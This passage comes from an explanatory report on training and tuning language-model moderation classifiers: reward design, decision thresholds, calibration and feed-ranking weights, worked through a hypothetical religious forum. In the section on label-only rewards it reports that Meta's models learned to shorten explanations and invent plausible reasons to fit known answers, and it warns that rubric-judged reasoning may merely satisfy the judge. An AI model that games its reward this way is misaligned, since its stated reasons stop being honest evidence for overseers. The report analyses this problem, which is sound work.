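where ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio close to 1, which limits how far one round of training can move the model. GRPO normally also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, but Meta's researchers got better results without it.

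Suppose the model writes eight answers about the forum member who condemns the insult, and only two correctly allow the comment. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two correct answers get an A of about 1.73 and the six wrong ones about −0.58, so training makes the model more likely to allow the comment. If all eight answers get the same reward, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the case.

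Reinforcement learning depends on the model already finding the right answer some of the time. On one of Meta's tasks, it raised the share of single answers that were correct from 72 to 82 per cent in a model that had first learned from labelled examples. The researchers think this happened mainly because the model selected more reliably among answers it could already produce.

### What went wrong when only the label counted

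At first the researchers rewarded only a correct final label. During training, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, until some were little more than "true" or "false". The number of factual errors fell too, but mostly because short explanations contain few statements that could be wrong.

The model also learned to write plausible reasons to fit the known answer. An invented explanation earned the same reward as a sound one if both ended in the right label. Models that began with reinforcement learning often ignored instructions or made them up. Models that had first trained on examples kept a tidy structure but made more claims that the policy didn't support.

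As a repair, the researchers added up four rewards:

R = a₁ × accuracy + a₂ × format + a₃ × length + a₄ × rubric.

The accuracy reward is for giving the correct label, the format reward is for laying out the answer as the prompt requires, and the length reward is for keeping the length of the reasoning within a target range. For the rubric reward, a language model or a person checks the reasoning against set questions, such as whether it compares two profile pictures correctly. Each reward has a weight of one quarter, so if each ranges from 0 to 1, an answer with the wrong label can still receive up to three quarters of the maximum total.

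The table gives the results for one task, with the researchers' intervals for F1 in brackets.

| Model | Rewards | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Accuracy and format | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) |
| Qwen3 8B | Accuracy, format and length | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) |
| Qwen3 8B | All four | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Accuracy and format | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
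| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Accuracy, format and length | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | All four | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

The rubric raised F1 for both models, while the length reward helped only one. The intervals overlap, so the true gains could be much smaller or larger than 0.12 and 0.13. Even with all four rewards, nearly half of what the models flagged was not a violation.

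Other settings also had large effects. When the researchers increased the number of answers the model processed before each update from 128 to 1,024, recall at 90 per cent precision rose from 0.18 to 0.81 on the same task. A small platform with little computing power might not get close to the published results.

### A few hundred examples instead of tens of thousands

The most attractive claim for the forum is that reinforcement learning needs few labels. Meta's researchers report that reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples (661 for one task and 200 for another) often matched or beat ordinary training on tens of thousands, which they describe as at least ten times more efficient.

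They also claim a hundredfold gain, based on a single experiment. They had a model answer each of 677 training examples six times and kept the 61 on which its answers disagreed. Training on these 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677. This fits the formula, since the model learns nothing from a case on which all its answers earn the same reward. A platform could find the cases that produce disagreement before labelling them, because it only has to compare the model's answers with each other.

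Meta tested small models on three tasks that it doesn't identify, using its own data, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. The hundredfold figure comes from one task and one model. That model's F1 of 0.88 is far above the 0.61 it reached on the same task in the reward experiment, perhaps because the test set or training settings were different. The few hundred labels came from trained experts, who are slow and expensive.

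OpenAI's remark that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples can beat gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't contradict Meta's claim. Gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy without training on the platform's cases, while Meta trained its model on cases from each task. That training may make a policy change harder, because the forum could edit the prompt but the model's weights would still reflect decisions under the old rule. Meta's researchers don't report testing a policy change after training, so the forum would have to do that itself.

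### Whether to trust the stated reasons

The explanation that the forum's prompt asks for may not reveal the cause of an error, although it seems the easiest way to trace one. Meta's models wrote reasons to fit an answer, and LPG cited clauses that barely affected its verdicts. In the audit of reclaimed slurs, Chance and Chang found that new definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

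OpenAI and Meta take opposite approaches to training a classifier's reasoning. OpenAI did not directly reward or penalise the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard, because it wants people to be able to see how the model reaches a decision. It warns that the reasoning can therefore contain invented material, including rules that are not in the supplied policy. Meta's rubric rewards reasoning that follows the policy. This should produce more orderly explanations, but a model may also learn to write whatever satisfies the judge, which would make its reasons weaker evidence of how it decided. OpenAI's approach also has a weakness, since Meta found that its own models' explanations deteriorated when the reward depended only on the label.

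Written reasoning helped models follow a changed rule, so it can still improve a decision even when it poorly describes how the model made that decision. The forum should treat a stated reason as a hypothesis to test. For example, if the model says it removed a comment for comparing Quakers to vermin, the curators can replace "vermin" with "neighbours" and resubmit the comment. If the model removes it again and gives a new reason, the comparison probably didn't decide the case. The forum should run these checks on a sample before sending the model's explanations to members, who might otherwise appeal against a reason that didn't affect the removal.

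## Choosing thresholds and actions

The forum's classifier gives a score of 0.83 to the comment that quotes an insult to condemn it. The curators' rule defines which comments are allowed, but not the score at which the forum should hide one. That threshold depends on how bad it is to hide an acceptable comment and how bad it is to leave up one that breaks the rule. The policy is incomplete until someone chooses the threshold, and an engineer who keeps the software's default of 0.5 has made that choice, probably without realizing it.

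### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a comment breaks the rule, W the cost of removing a harmless comment and M the cost of missing a violation. If the forum removes the comment, the expected cost is (1 − p)W. If it leaves the comment up, the expected cost is pM. Removal is the better choice when pM > (1 − p)W, which rearranges to

p > W / (W + M).

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a wrongful removal. If a miss is four times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and the forum should remove many comments that are probably harmless. If a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.9. The forum's current threshold of 0.8 therefore implies that a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a miss, and curators who find that ratio absurd should change the threshold.

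*Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) applies the same rule to malicious edits. Once a false alarm was counted as more than 30 times as bad as a miss, the best threshold in practice was 1, so the program was no longer useful. With a weak classifier, curators who care that much about wrongful removals can't automate removal.

Many curators would struggle to put a number on these costs. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) instead proposes requiring automated decisions to be at least as precise as human ones, then maximising recall. This avoids arguing about costs, but it also adopts whatever balance the human reviewers had already struck.

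### A million posts a day

Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day, and 5,000 of them (0.5 per cent) break its rules. It can run its classifier at a strict or a loose setting.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 95% |
| Precision | 90% | 50% |
| Violations caught | 4,000 | 4,750 |
| Violations missed | 1,000 | 250 |
| Harmless posts removed | about 444 | 4,750 |

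Lowering the threshold catches 750 more violations but wrongly removes about 4,300 more posts. This is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 5.7 times as bad as a wrongful removal, so curators who consider a miss four times as bad should keep the high threshold. The low threshold's 50 per cent precision makes it look better than it is, because that figure averages over all removals. Only about 15 per cent of the additional posts it removes are violations.

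High precision is hard to reach here because harmless posts outnumber violations by 199 to 1. To remove only 444 of the 995,000 harmless posts, the classifier can misclassify only about one in 2,200 of them. If it misclassified 1 per cent of harmless posts, it would wrongly remove 9,950, and with 4,000 violations caught, precision would be 29 per cent.

According to IT-Online's *TikTok removed over 1-million SA videos in Q1* (2026), TikTok removed 184 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5 per cent of uploads. Automated systems took down 178 million of them. TikTok reinstated 8.8 million of the removed videos, or 4.8 per cent, after further review. The true share of mistaken removals may be higher, since some users never ask for a review.

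### Actions other than removal

A platform can take milder actions than removing a post. In the same quarter, TikTok issued warnings or withdrew earnings in 58 million live sessions. Milder actions do less damage when used by mistake, so they can have lower thresholds. The cost rule still applies, where W is the harm from using the action on a harmless comment and M is the harm from not using it on an attack.

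Sending a comment to a person is different because it costs the same whether or not the comment breaks the rule. Call that cost R, and assume that the reviewer always decides correctly. Review is better than leaving the comment up when pM > R, and better than removing it when (1 − p)W > R. The forum should therefore send a comment to a person when

R/M < p < 1 − R/W.

If a miss has a loss of 1, a wrongful removal 4 and a review 0.4, this band runs from 0.4 to 0.9. The threshold for automatic removal has risen from 0.8 to 0.9 because the forum can now send doubtful comments to a reviewer. The condemnation, which scored 0.83, therefore goes to a person, who will probably notice the second sentence.

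With illustrative costs for the other actions, the forum's thresholds might look like this.

| Action | Score | Reason for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hide from members under 18 | 0.1 and above | Adults can still read the comment, so a mistake is only a ninth as bad as a miss. |
| Warn the writer | 0.25 and above | An undeserved warning is annoying but silences nobody. It is a third as bad as a miss. |
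| Demote | 0.4 to 0.9 | A mistake is two thirds as bad as a miss, and lasts only until a reviewer decides. |
| Send to a person | 0.4 to 0.9 | A review costs 0.4 times as much as a miss. |
| Remove | Above 0.9 | Below this score, a review is cheaper than the risk of a wrongful removal. |

Each action reduces what the next one can achieve. For example, once an attack is demoted, fewer people see it, so any further action protects fewer readers. The curators should therefore test the thresholds together.

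The middle band takes up reviewers' time. Suppose the forum's 10,000 daily comments, including 100 violations, receive these scores:

| Score | Comments | Violations among them |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 40 | 38 |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 60 | 36 |
| 0.25 to 0.4 | 40 | 12 |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | 50 | 8 |
| Below 0.1 | 9,810 | 6 |

Assuming each review takes three minutes, the middle band needs three hours of review a day. Extending it down to 0.25 would take two more hours and find 12 more attacks. Reading everything below 0.1 would take about 490 hours and find six. If the volunteers have only two hours a day, the band has to shrink, and the threshold will then depend on the number of volunteers instead of the costs.

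Large platforms face this problem in many queues at once. *QUEST* (2021) describes simulating the queues under different settings, because using reviewers well depends on the thresholds for every market and queue. Platforms can also save time by taking items out of review queues. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes using language models to do this when the company is highly confident that the items break no rule.

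### When a score is not a probability

The threshold rule works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the comments it scores at 0.8 are violations, and likewise at other scores. Suppose only 60 per cent of the forum's comments with scores around 0.9 are attacks. If a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a miss, removing such a comment has an expected harm of 0.4 × 4, or 1.6, while leaving it up has an expected harm of 0.6. The forum would be removing comments that it should keep, given how it weighs the two errors.

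Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It is calculated by sorting decisions into bands by confidence, finding the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct decisions in each band, and averaging those differences, weighted by the number of decisions in each band. A low ECE can hide a serious problem. In *Safety-Flag*, Llama-3.1-8B had a calibration error of 0.03 on harmful items but 0.73 on harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest overall calibration error of the models compared, but it missed more harmful items than any other.

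The forum can check calibration by labelling a sample of comments from each band. If scores are merely too high or too low, a simple correction may be enough. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that, for a classifier that gives only a label, rescaling all scores by a single number reduced the error from 4.3 to 1.5 per cent.

### Why reasoning models are so sure

That correction doesn't help much with models that reason in writing before they answer, because nearly all their scores are close to 0 or 1. A model that answers directly divides its probability between "violates" and "allowed". A reasoning model writes an argument first, and the argument usually contains the conclusion by the time the model reaches the label. The label's probability then measures how well the label fits that argument, not how likely the model was to write an argument for the other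 label.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) showed this by interrupting a model after each piece of its reasoning and making it answer. In one example, the probability the model gave that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9 per cent initially to 99 per cent by the end of its reasoning.

Reasoning improved the models' overall accuracy but made them worse at strict thresholds. When a fine-tuned Llama model was allowed to flag at most 1 per cent of safe items, it caught 40.0 per cent of unsafe ones without reasoning and 13.8 per cent with it. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports a similar drop in a model with 99.8 per cent of its scores at 0 or 1. On the forum, such a model would score almost no comments between 0.4 and 0.9, so comments that should go to a person would be removed or left up automatically.

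Reinforcement learning doesn't solve this calibration problem. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen models on a moderation dataset. For all three, reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy than ordinary training on labels, but calibration errors of 11 to 12 points, compared with 4 to 5. Their remedy, which adjusts the probability of the final label directly during training, reduced the error by up to 9 points across their tests while keeping the accuracy.

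Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. *Safety-Flag* found that, for every model, confidence stated on a scale from 1 to 10 was better calibrated than the label's probability. Chegini and colleagues, however, found that stated confidence caught no violations on several datasets when at most 1 per cent of safe items could be flagged. Both findings can be true, since a ten-point scale may be well calibrated on average but too coarse to separate the clearest violations from the rest.

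The forum should also count confident mistakes separately, because automatic removals happen before any reviewer sees the comment. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measures the share of items that a model gets wrong with more than 90 per cent confidence. Qwen3Guard, one of the best classifiers in its tests, did considerably worse on this measure than the researchers' own model.

### Meta's two remedies

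*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* describes two ways to get more useful scores from a reasoning model without retraining it. One is to have the model answer several times and average the scores. In symbols,

P(y | q) = Σ_r P(y | r, q) P(r | q),

where q is the prompt, y the label and r one possible line of reasoning. If three of four answers treat the forum member's quotation as an attack and one recognises the condemnation, the average is about 0.75 and the comment goes to a person.

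On one of Meta's tasks, this method raised recall at 90 per cent precision by 0.03 to 0.05, and using more than four answers gave no further gain. The baseline was a model that always chose the most probable next word. Letting the model vary its wording raised recall by 0.03 with a single answer, so averaging added at most 0.02 and required four times the computing.

The other remedy is to have the model reconsider. It makes a first decision, answers specific questions about the evidence, such as whether the content includes a web address, and then makes a final decision, which supplies the score. On a different task, recall at 90 per cent precision rose from 0.05 to 0.59. A summary of precision and recall over all thresholds rose much less, from 0.77 to 0.89, which suggests that the model had already ranked most items fairly well but had put some confident mistakes at the top.

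The gain is large, but it comes from a single task. The forum could test the method easily, since its prompt already contains six questions that could serve as the evidence. Chegini and colleagues propose another easy fix, which is to combine a model's scores with and without reasoning. The combination kept most of the strengths of both.

### Who should set the costs

Engineers can find the threshold that meets a target, but someone has to give them the target. Curators are the obvious choice because they answer for the policy, but most of the harm from mistakes falls on other people, namely writers whose posts are wrongly removed and people targeted by attacks that the system misses.

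In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) showed social media users 40 English tweets and a fictional platform's decisions about them. Of these users, 68 could express approval or disapproval with any number they liked. After rescaling, the average ratings were −28.1 for missed hate speech, −16.7 for a wrongly flagged post and −4.8 for a post waiting for a human moderator.

The cost rule gives a removal threshold of 0.37 for these figures. But participants also valued correct decisions, at 18.2 for catching hate speech and 36.3 for leaving a harmless post alone. If W and M include the loss of those benefits, the threshold is 0.53. Lammerts and colleagues conclude that users would rather put up with hate speech than see an innocent person punished, although their participants rated missing hate speech as worse than removing a harmless post. Curators can use a survey to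 inform their choice of threshold, but they still have to make that choice themselves.

The costs also don't determine how much work goes to reviewers. When the researchers counted only mistakes and delays, the best thresholds sent 20 to 32 per cent of posts to people on data like the training data, and at least 98 per cent on tweets from another source. (The classifiers were older and much weaker than current models.)

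The threshold should be lower where a miss would do more harm. Missing a call to attack a Quaker meeting house is worse than missing an affectionate joke about Quakers, so the forum could set a threshold of 0.2 for question 3 of its prompt, which covers calls for harm and addresses. Meta similarly looks for severe violations itself and relies more on users' reports for lesser ones. The Tribune's *Meta acted on 5.3 mn pieces of child exploitation content* (2026) reports that the company acted on 33.2 million items of child exploitation material worldwide in the first half of 2026, over 97 per cent of them before anyone reported them. Meta also takes the reader into account, and proactively hides bullying from teenagers.

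Setting different thresholds for different groups is harder to justify. The argument for it is that an attack on a small minority may drive its few members off the forum, while a large group can withstand the same words. But the curators would have to rank groups by vulnerability, and every group would have a reason to dispute its place. The same group can also be harmed both by wrongful removals and by harmful posts that stay up. EFF (2025), a digital rights organisation, noted reports that mistakes by Meta's automated systems had led to heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. After Meta loosened enforcement, the advocacy group GLAAD reported more harmful content aimed at LGBTQIA+ people, according to SMEX, another digital rights organisation. Moving the threshold for that group would reduce one of these harms only by increasing the other.

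Correcting unequal calibration is a better first step. If a score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of a violation in English but 60 per cent in Hindi, a single threshold treats Hindi speakers worse. Recalibrating the scores for each language applies the same standard of evidence to everyone, without anyone having to decide whose feelings count for more.

### Meta's change of January 2025

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would require much higher confidence before its filters removed content, because they were wrongly removing too much. In remarks quoted by Truth on the Market (2025), a law and economics blog, he called this "a trade-off" and accepted that Meta would catch less bad content. FIRE, a free-speech group that welcomed the change, reports that Meta also raised the confidence it required before demoting content.

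Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 75 per cent. Higher thresholds were only part of the cause, since Meta also switched off some error-prone systems and added layers of review.

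A fall in the number of mistakes is weak evidence of better decisions because, as Social Media Today points out, a platform that removes less will make fewer wrongful removals anyway. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that Meta's removals fell by as much as half. Precision is more informative, and Meta now publishes it. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives more than 90 per cent for Facebook and more than 87 per cent for Instagram, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91 and 92 per cent for mid-2026. These figures are an improvement on the 80 to 90 per cent implied for December 2024, though perhaps a small one. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company's reviewers label samples of the content it acted on, so the figures measure agreement with Meta's current rules.

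The effect on misses is harder to judge. In early 2025, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to about 0.09 per cent, which Meta attributed partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. By mid-2026 it was 0.20–0.21 per cent, about three times the original level. Meta gives other reasons for the later increases, including real-world events and changes in how reviewers label the samples. Prevalence fell for a time in late 2025, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes to adjustments in its detection technology. Meta reports stable prevalence for most other categories, but SMEX objects that the company now measures it under the looser rules of January 2025, under which newly permitted posts don't count as misses.

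Outside tests suggest that moderation misses many violations. According to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026), Instagram removed 19 of the 253 accounts and posts that the Anti-Defamation League reported as hateful or extremist. But the League chose the items by its own judgement, and the test measured Meta's handling of reports more than its thresholds.

Complaints about wrongful removals have also continued. In *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), employees describe automated systems that remove legitimate content, especially in languages other than English. Meta replies that its newer AI makes 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and catches 10 per cent more violations. A better model can reduce both wrongful removals and missed violations, which changing the threshold can't do. Meta's report on the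 first quarter of 2025 doesn't give the old or new thresholds, so outsiders can't work out how many missed violations the company now accepts to avoid one wrongful removal.

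## Building the ranking objective

After the forum decides which comments to hide, it has to rank the rest. To do this, it needs a value function that scores each comment for each reader, weighing the chance that the reader will reply against the chance that they will regret having read it. The function's weights commit the platform to exact trade-offs that its policies leave open.

### The formula

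Ranking starts with predictions. Meta's *Ranking and content* describes how Facebook uses thousands of signals, such as the posts a person has liked or commented on, to predict what will interest them. The value function then adds up the predictions. For a reader u and a post i, the score is

V(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(u, i) + Σⱼ vⱼ qⱼ(i).

Here pₖ(u, i) is the predicted probability that the reader will take action k, such as liking or replying, and wₖ is the weight of that action. The second sum covers quality scores, which are the same for every reader. For example, qⱼ(i) may be a classifier's estimate that the post is borderline, and its weight vⱼ is negative if the platform wants to show less such material. The system sorts posts by V.

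Models learn the predictions from records of what users did and how raters labelled posts, but those records don't determine how many likes a reply is worth. Someone has to choose the weights, or at least the target that a program tunes them to meet. Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling every weight leaves the order unchanged.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a weighted sum like this as the typical core of a ranking algorithm. The full version often has hundreds more terms, or weights that change with context.

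### Two posts

Suppose the forum has to order two posts. Post A is a bitter remark from the thread about religious doctrine that stops just short of degrading anyone. Post B explains how a Quaker meeting works without a minister. The forum's models make these predictions for one reader:

| Prediction | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Reader likes it | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Reader replies | 0.05 | 0.01 |
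| Reader would call it worth their time | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Post is borderline | 0.40 | 0.02 |

With a weight of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply, A scores 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60 and B scores 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18. A ranks first, almost entirely because it is likely to get more replies.

The curators want less contempt, so the engineers add a weight of w for "worth their time" and −w for "borderline". The scores become

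A: 0.60 + 0.30w − 0.40w = 0.60 − 0.10w

B: 0.18 + 0.60w − 0.02w = 0.18 + 0.58w.

B overtakes A when 0.68w > 0.42, or when w is above about 0.62. That threshold isn't in any policy document. If an engineer picks 0.5 because it looks moderate, A still scores higher, 0.55 to 0.47. The bitter remark would then still rank first, even though the forum aims to reduce contempt and the formula includes a term for it.

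The required weight also depends on the other numbers. If a new version of the borderline classifier scored A at 0.20 instead of 0.40, w would have to exceed 0.88. If w stayed at 0.7, installing that classifier would put A back above B.

### What X's releases show

Twitter, now X, published its ranking formula in 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan calls this a first for a major social media platform. Twitter had to publish the formula's weights separately because it stored them outside the code, where engineers could adjust them often.

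The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reports that the first version counted a like as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered as 75 retweets. Twitter soon changed the file, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives some of the new values.

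These figures are now out of date, because X released a rebuilt system in 2026 and added the weights in August. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* reports several of the new weights, and *X published the real rules of reach*, from the marketing agency Foreground Digital (2026), gives a longer list. The two articles agree on most values but not on the weight of a follow, which is 8 in one and 4 in the other.

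| Predicted action | First version, 2023 | Revised version, 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 27 | 13.5 | 5 |

The weight of a reply fell from 54 times that of a like to 27 times and then to 10 times, the same ratio as in the forum's example. X may value replies less than it did, but the new model may also predict them differently, which would change the effect of a given weight.

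The weight for a profile click also fell from 12 in the revised 2023 version to 0 in August 2026. According to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, the weight for a report went from about −369 in the old system to −234. The August list also includes weights of 20 for copying a post's link and −43.2 for "not interested".

As JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, the weights multiply predictions about one reader, not the likes and reports that a post has already received. People who claimed after the August release that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5) had misread the negative weight on reports. If a reader has a 10 per cent chance of liking a post and a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 and the report subtracts about 0.02. According to a comment in X's code, the weights also allow for how rare an action is. An outsider therefore can't tell how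 much of the −234 reflects X's dislike of reported posts and how much makes up for the rarity of reports.

X adjusts the sum before it sorts the posts. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts that the reader doesn't follow by 0.75. If one author has several posts in the same batch, the nth-ranked of them keeps a share of its score equal to

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹,

so the first keeps all of it, the second 62.5 per cent and the third about 44 per cent. These multipliers also express curation goals, such as preventing one person from filling a feed, and they interact with the weights. If the forum's reader followed the author of A but not the author of B, the same 0.75 discount would raise the weight that B needs from 0.62 to about 0.87.

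X keeps changing its ranking weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, X user Mick reports that a release later in 2026 raised the penalty for a predicted "not interested" to 55.72, from 43.2 in August. The weight of a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty shrank relative to a like, from about 86 likes to about 79, though Mick presents it as tougher.

Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that the August release also left out the systems that use X's language model, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules, because X feared that spammers would exploit them. Outsiders can study how X weighs likes against replies, but not how it identifies the posts it wants to restrict.

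### Four places to put a goal

People who argue about whether a platform "maximises engagement" may be talking about different things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can have an objective.

| Level | What it is | Typical measures | On the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topline objective | A goal for the whole company or a team | Daily users, revenue, views of violating content | More daily members, with less contempt |
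| Holdback objective | A comparison over 6 to 12 months with users who did not get the team's changes | Difference in daily users, views or quality | Daily members and contemptuous views after six months |
| Launch objective | A test of one change, usually for one or two weeks | Difference in clicks, views or quality | Replies and views after two weeks |
| Value function objective | The terms in the ranking formula | Predicted clicks, predicted quality | Predicted likes and replies |

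In the last column, contempt appears only in the first two rows, though nobody on the forum decided to ignore it. The engineer who runs a two-week test looks at replies and views because they are plentiful and change quickly, and the formula contains likes and replies because the forum already had models for them. Every team can meet its target while the feed becomes more contemptuous.

Small effects make this worse. If each of twenty launches raises the share of views that go to contemptuous comments by 1 per cent of its previous level, too little for a short test to detect, together they raise it by 22 per cent. The forum could detect the rise by withholding all twenty changes from a group of members, but only if it measured contempt in that group.

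A goal can also pass down the levels unchanged. In October 2026, Elon Musk announced a ranking model that better predicts how long someone will look at a post, and another that finds posts people read to the end. He also shared a chart of X's "daily user active seconds", according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. Time is an easy goal to pass down because the company's total is the sum of the seconds that the model predicts for each post. Contempt has no unit like seconds, so somebody has to build a measure of it before it can enter the formula.

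### Short tests and long effects

A launch test assumes that the first two weeks indicate what will follow. In the two best-known experiments on quality scores, they did not.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which YouTube ranked trashy, tabloid-style videos lower. Three weeks later, watch time was down 0.5 per cent. By three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group that still had the old ranking. A standard launch test would have ended while watch time was still down, and a team with a watch-time target would probably have dropped the change.

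By contrast, Facebook's experiment with fewer quality terms, mentioned earlier, slightly increased activity after a month but reduced it after two years. The terms that mattered most were those against clickbait and "ad farms", pages that exist to show advertisements. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that misleading headlines get clicks immediately, while the disappointment builds up over many visits until people open the app less often.

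Both results are old and reached the public indirectly. YouTube's figures come from Goodrow, who worked there, as quoted in a 2017 book, and Facebook's come from leaked documents and a journalist's book. Companies have also run many unpublished experiments, and some quality terms may permanently reduce the number of users. Participants in the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper generally believed that many types of quality score help retain users over the long term, though they did not claim that all do.

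The lesson for the forum is to keep a few hundred members on the old ranking for a year after a change. This takes little effort, but the forum may be too small for it to work. An effect of half a per cent is detectable among millions of YouTube viewers, but random variation would hide it among a few hundred members.

### The case for predicted engagement

If replies cause so much trouble, the forum could drop the predictions and show the newest posts first. Large platforms have tested this, and people used them less.

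| Test of a mostly chronological feed | Result |
|---|---|
| Facebook, reported in 2018 | Time spent fell by 3 per cent after 10 days and was still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | Time spent fell by 20 per cent on average over three months |
| Instagram, 2020 | Time spent fell by 10 per cent on average over three months |
| Twitter, long-term group that began in 2016 | About 38 per cent fewer posts seen per day |

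Chronological feeds didn't improve quality either. In the 2020 tests, the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources rose by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram. On Twitter, people with the chronological feed saw about 8 per cent more "marginally abusive" posts. The normal feeds used quality scores as well as engagement, so switching off the ranking removed both.

That mixture also limits what the tests prove about engagement. They compared a complete ranking system with a nearly chronological one, so they don't isolate the effect of predicted likes and replies. They also changed the feed for only some viewers. If a whole platform switched, people might post differently and their friends might reply less, and tests of individual viewers can't measure those changes.

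Ranking by engagement can also be defended on principle, because engagement records what millions of people chose to do, while a quality score records what a few curators or raters think people should read. Anyone who thinks a forum's curators have narrow tastes has a reason to prefer ranking by replies. The argument is strongest for actions that take effort or express a clear intention. Workshop participants had found that long viewing, long comments and bookmarks were better signs that a user would keep coming back than quick taps. Similarly, when YouTube moved in 2012 from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time, clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long term.

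### When a reply stops meaning conversation

Platforms give replies a high weight because replying takes effort, but people also make that effort when they are furious. A proxy is a measure that a platform uses in place of what it wants, and it fails when ranking by it produces more of the measure without more of what the platform wants.

Facebook's 2018 shift to "meaningful social interactions" is the standard example of ranking by a proxy. The goal was for people to spend their time on the site in conversation with people they cared about, but the ranking had to use actions that a model could predict, such as comments and shares. Counting comments does not distinguish one that comforts a friend from one that insults a stranger.

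The company's own surveys found little of the intended benefit. In a 2018 comparison with users who kept the old ranking, the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction rose by 0.5 per cent. Effects on whether users found the feed relevant, or saw people who were important to them, were either barely statistically significant or not significant. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the change and a group that had gone six months without it. These results don't show that the change did harm, and because ranking experiments rarely move such broad measures, the surveys could have missed a real benefit.

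Several leaked Facebook analyses found that civic and health posts with high engagement tended to be low quality. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank civic content. Two other platforms at the workshop also ranked civic and health posts differently from other posts.

This repair takes account of where a comment appears, since a comment is good evidence of a meaningful interaction under a photograph of a friend's baby but poor evidence under a post about immigration. But it depends on another classifier to identify civic posts, and a misclassified post is scored with the wrong formula. On the forum, dropping the reply term for religious threads would cut A's score to 0.10 and B's to 0.08, since both posts are about religion. A would still come first, though by a much smaller margin. A thoughtful question about doctrine that had started a long and friendly discussion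 would also lose its points for replies.

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) argues that a system that learns from behaviour comes to favour quick emotional reactions, because they are more frequent and more alike from person to person than considered judgements, and so easier to predict. The reactions then become training data for the next version. The paper is theoretical and has no experiment of its own, but it explains why better predictions wouldn't help here. The forum's model may predict exactly right that 5 per cent of readers like this one would reply to A, but it is a mistake to treat those replies as a success.

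Authors, too, learn what the formula rewards. In 2019, Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. Their main tactic was to copy posts that had already attracted high engagement.

For a study of X published in 2026, 715 American users filled in a questionnaire about their values and installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values. This effect was stronger for Democrats, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine. Replies made up less than 7 per cent of interactions but counted for much more than likes.

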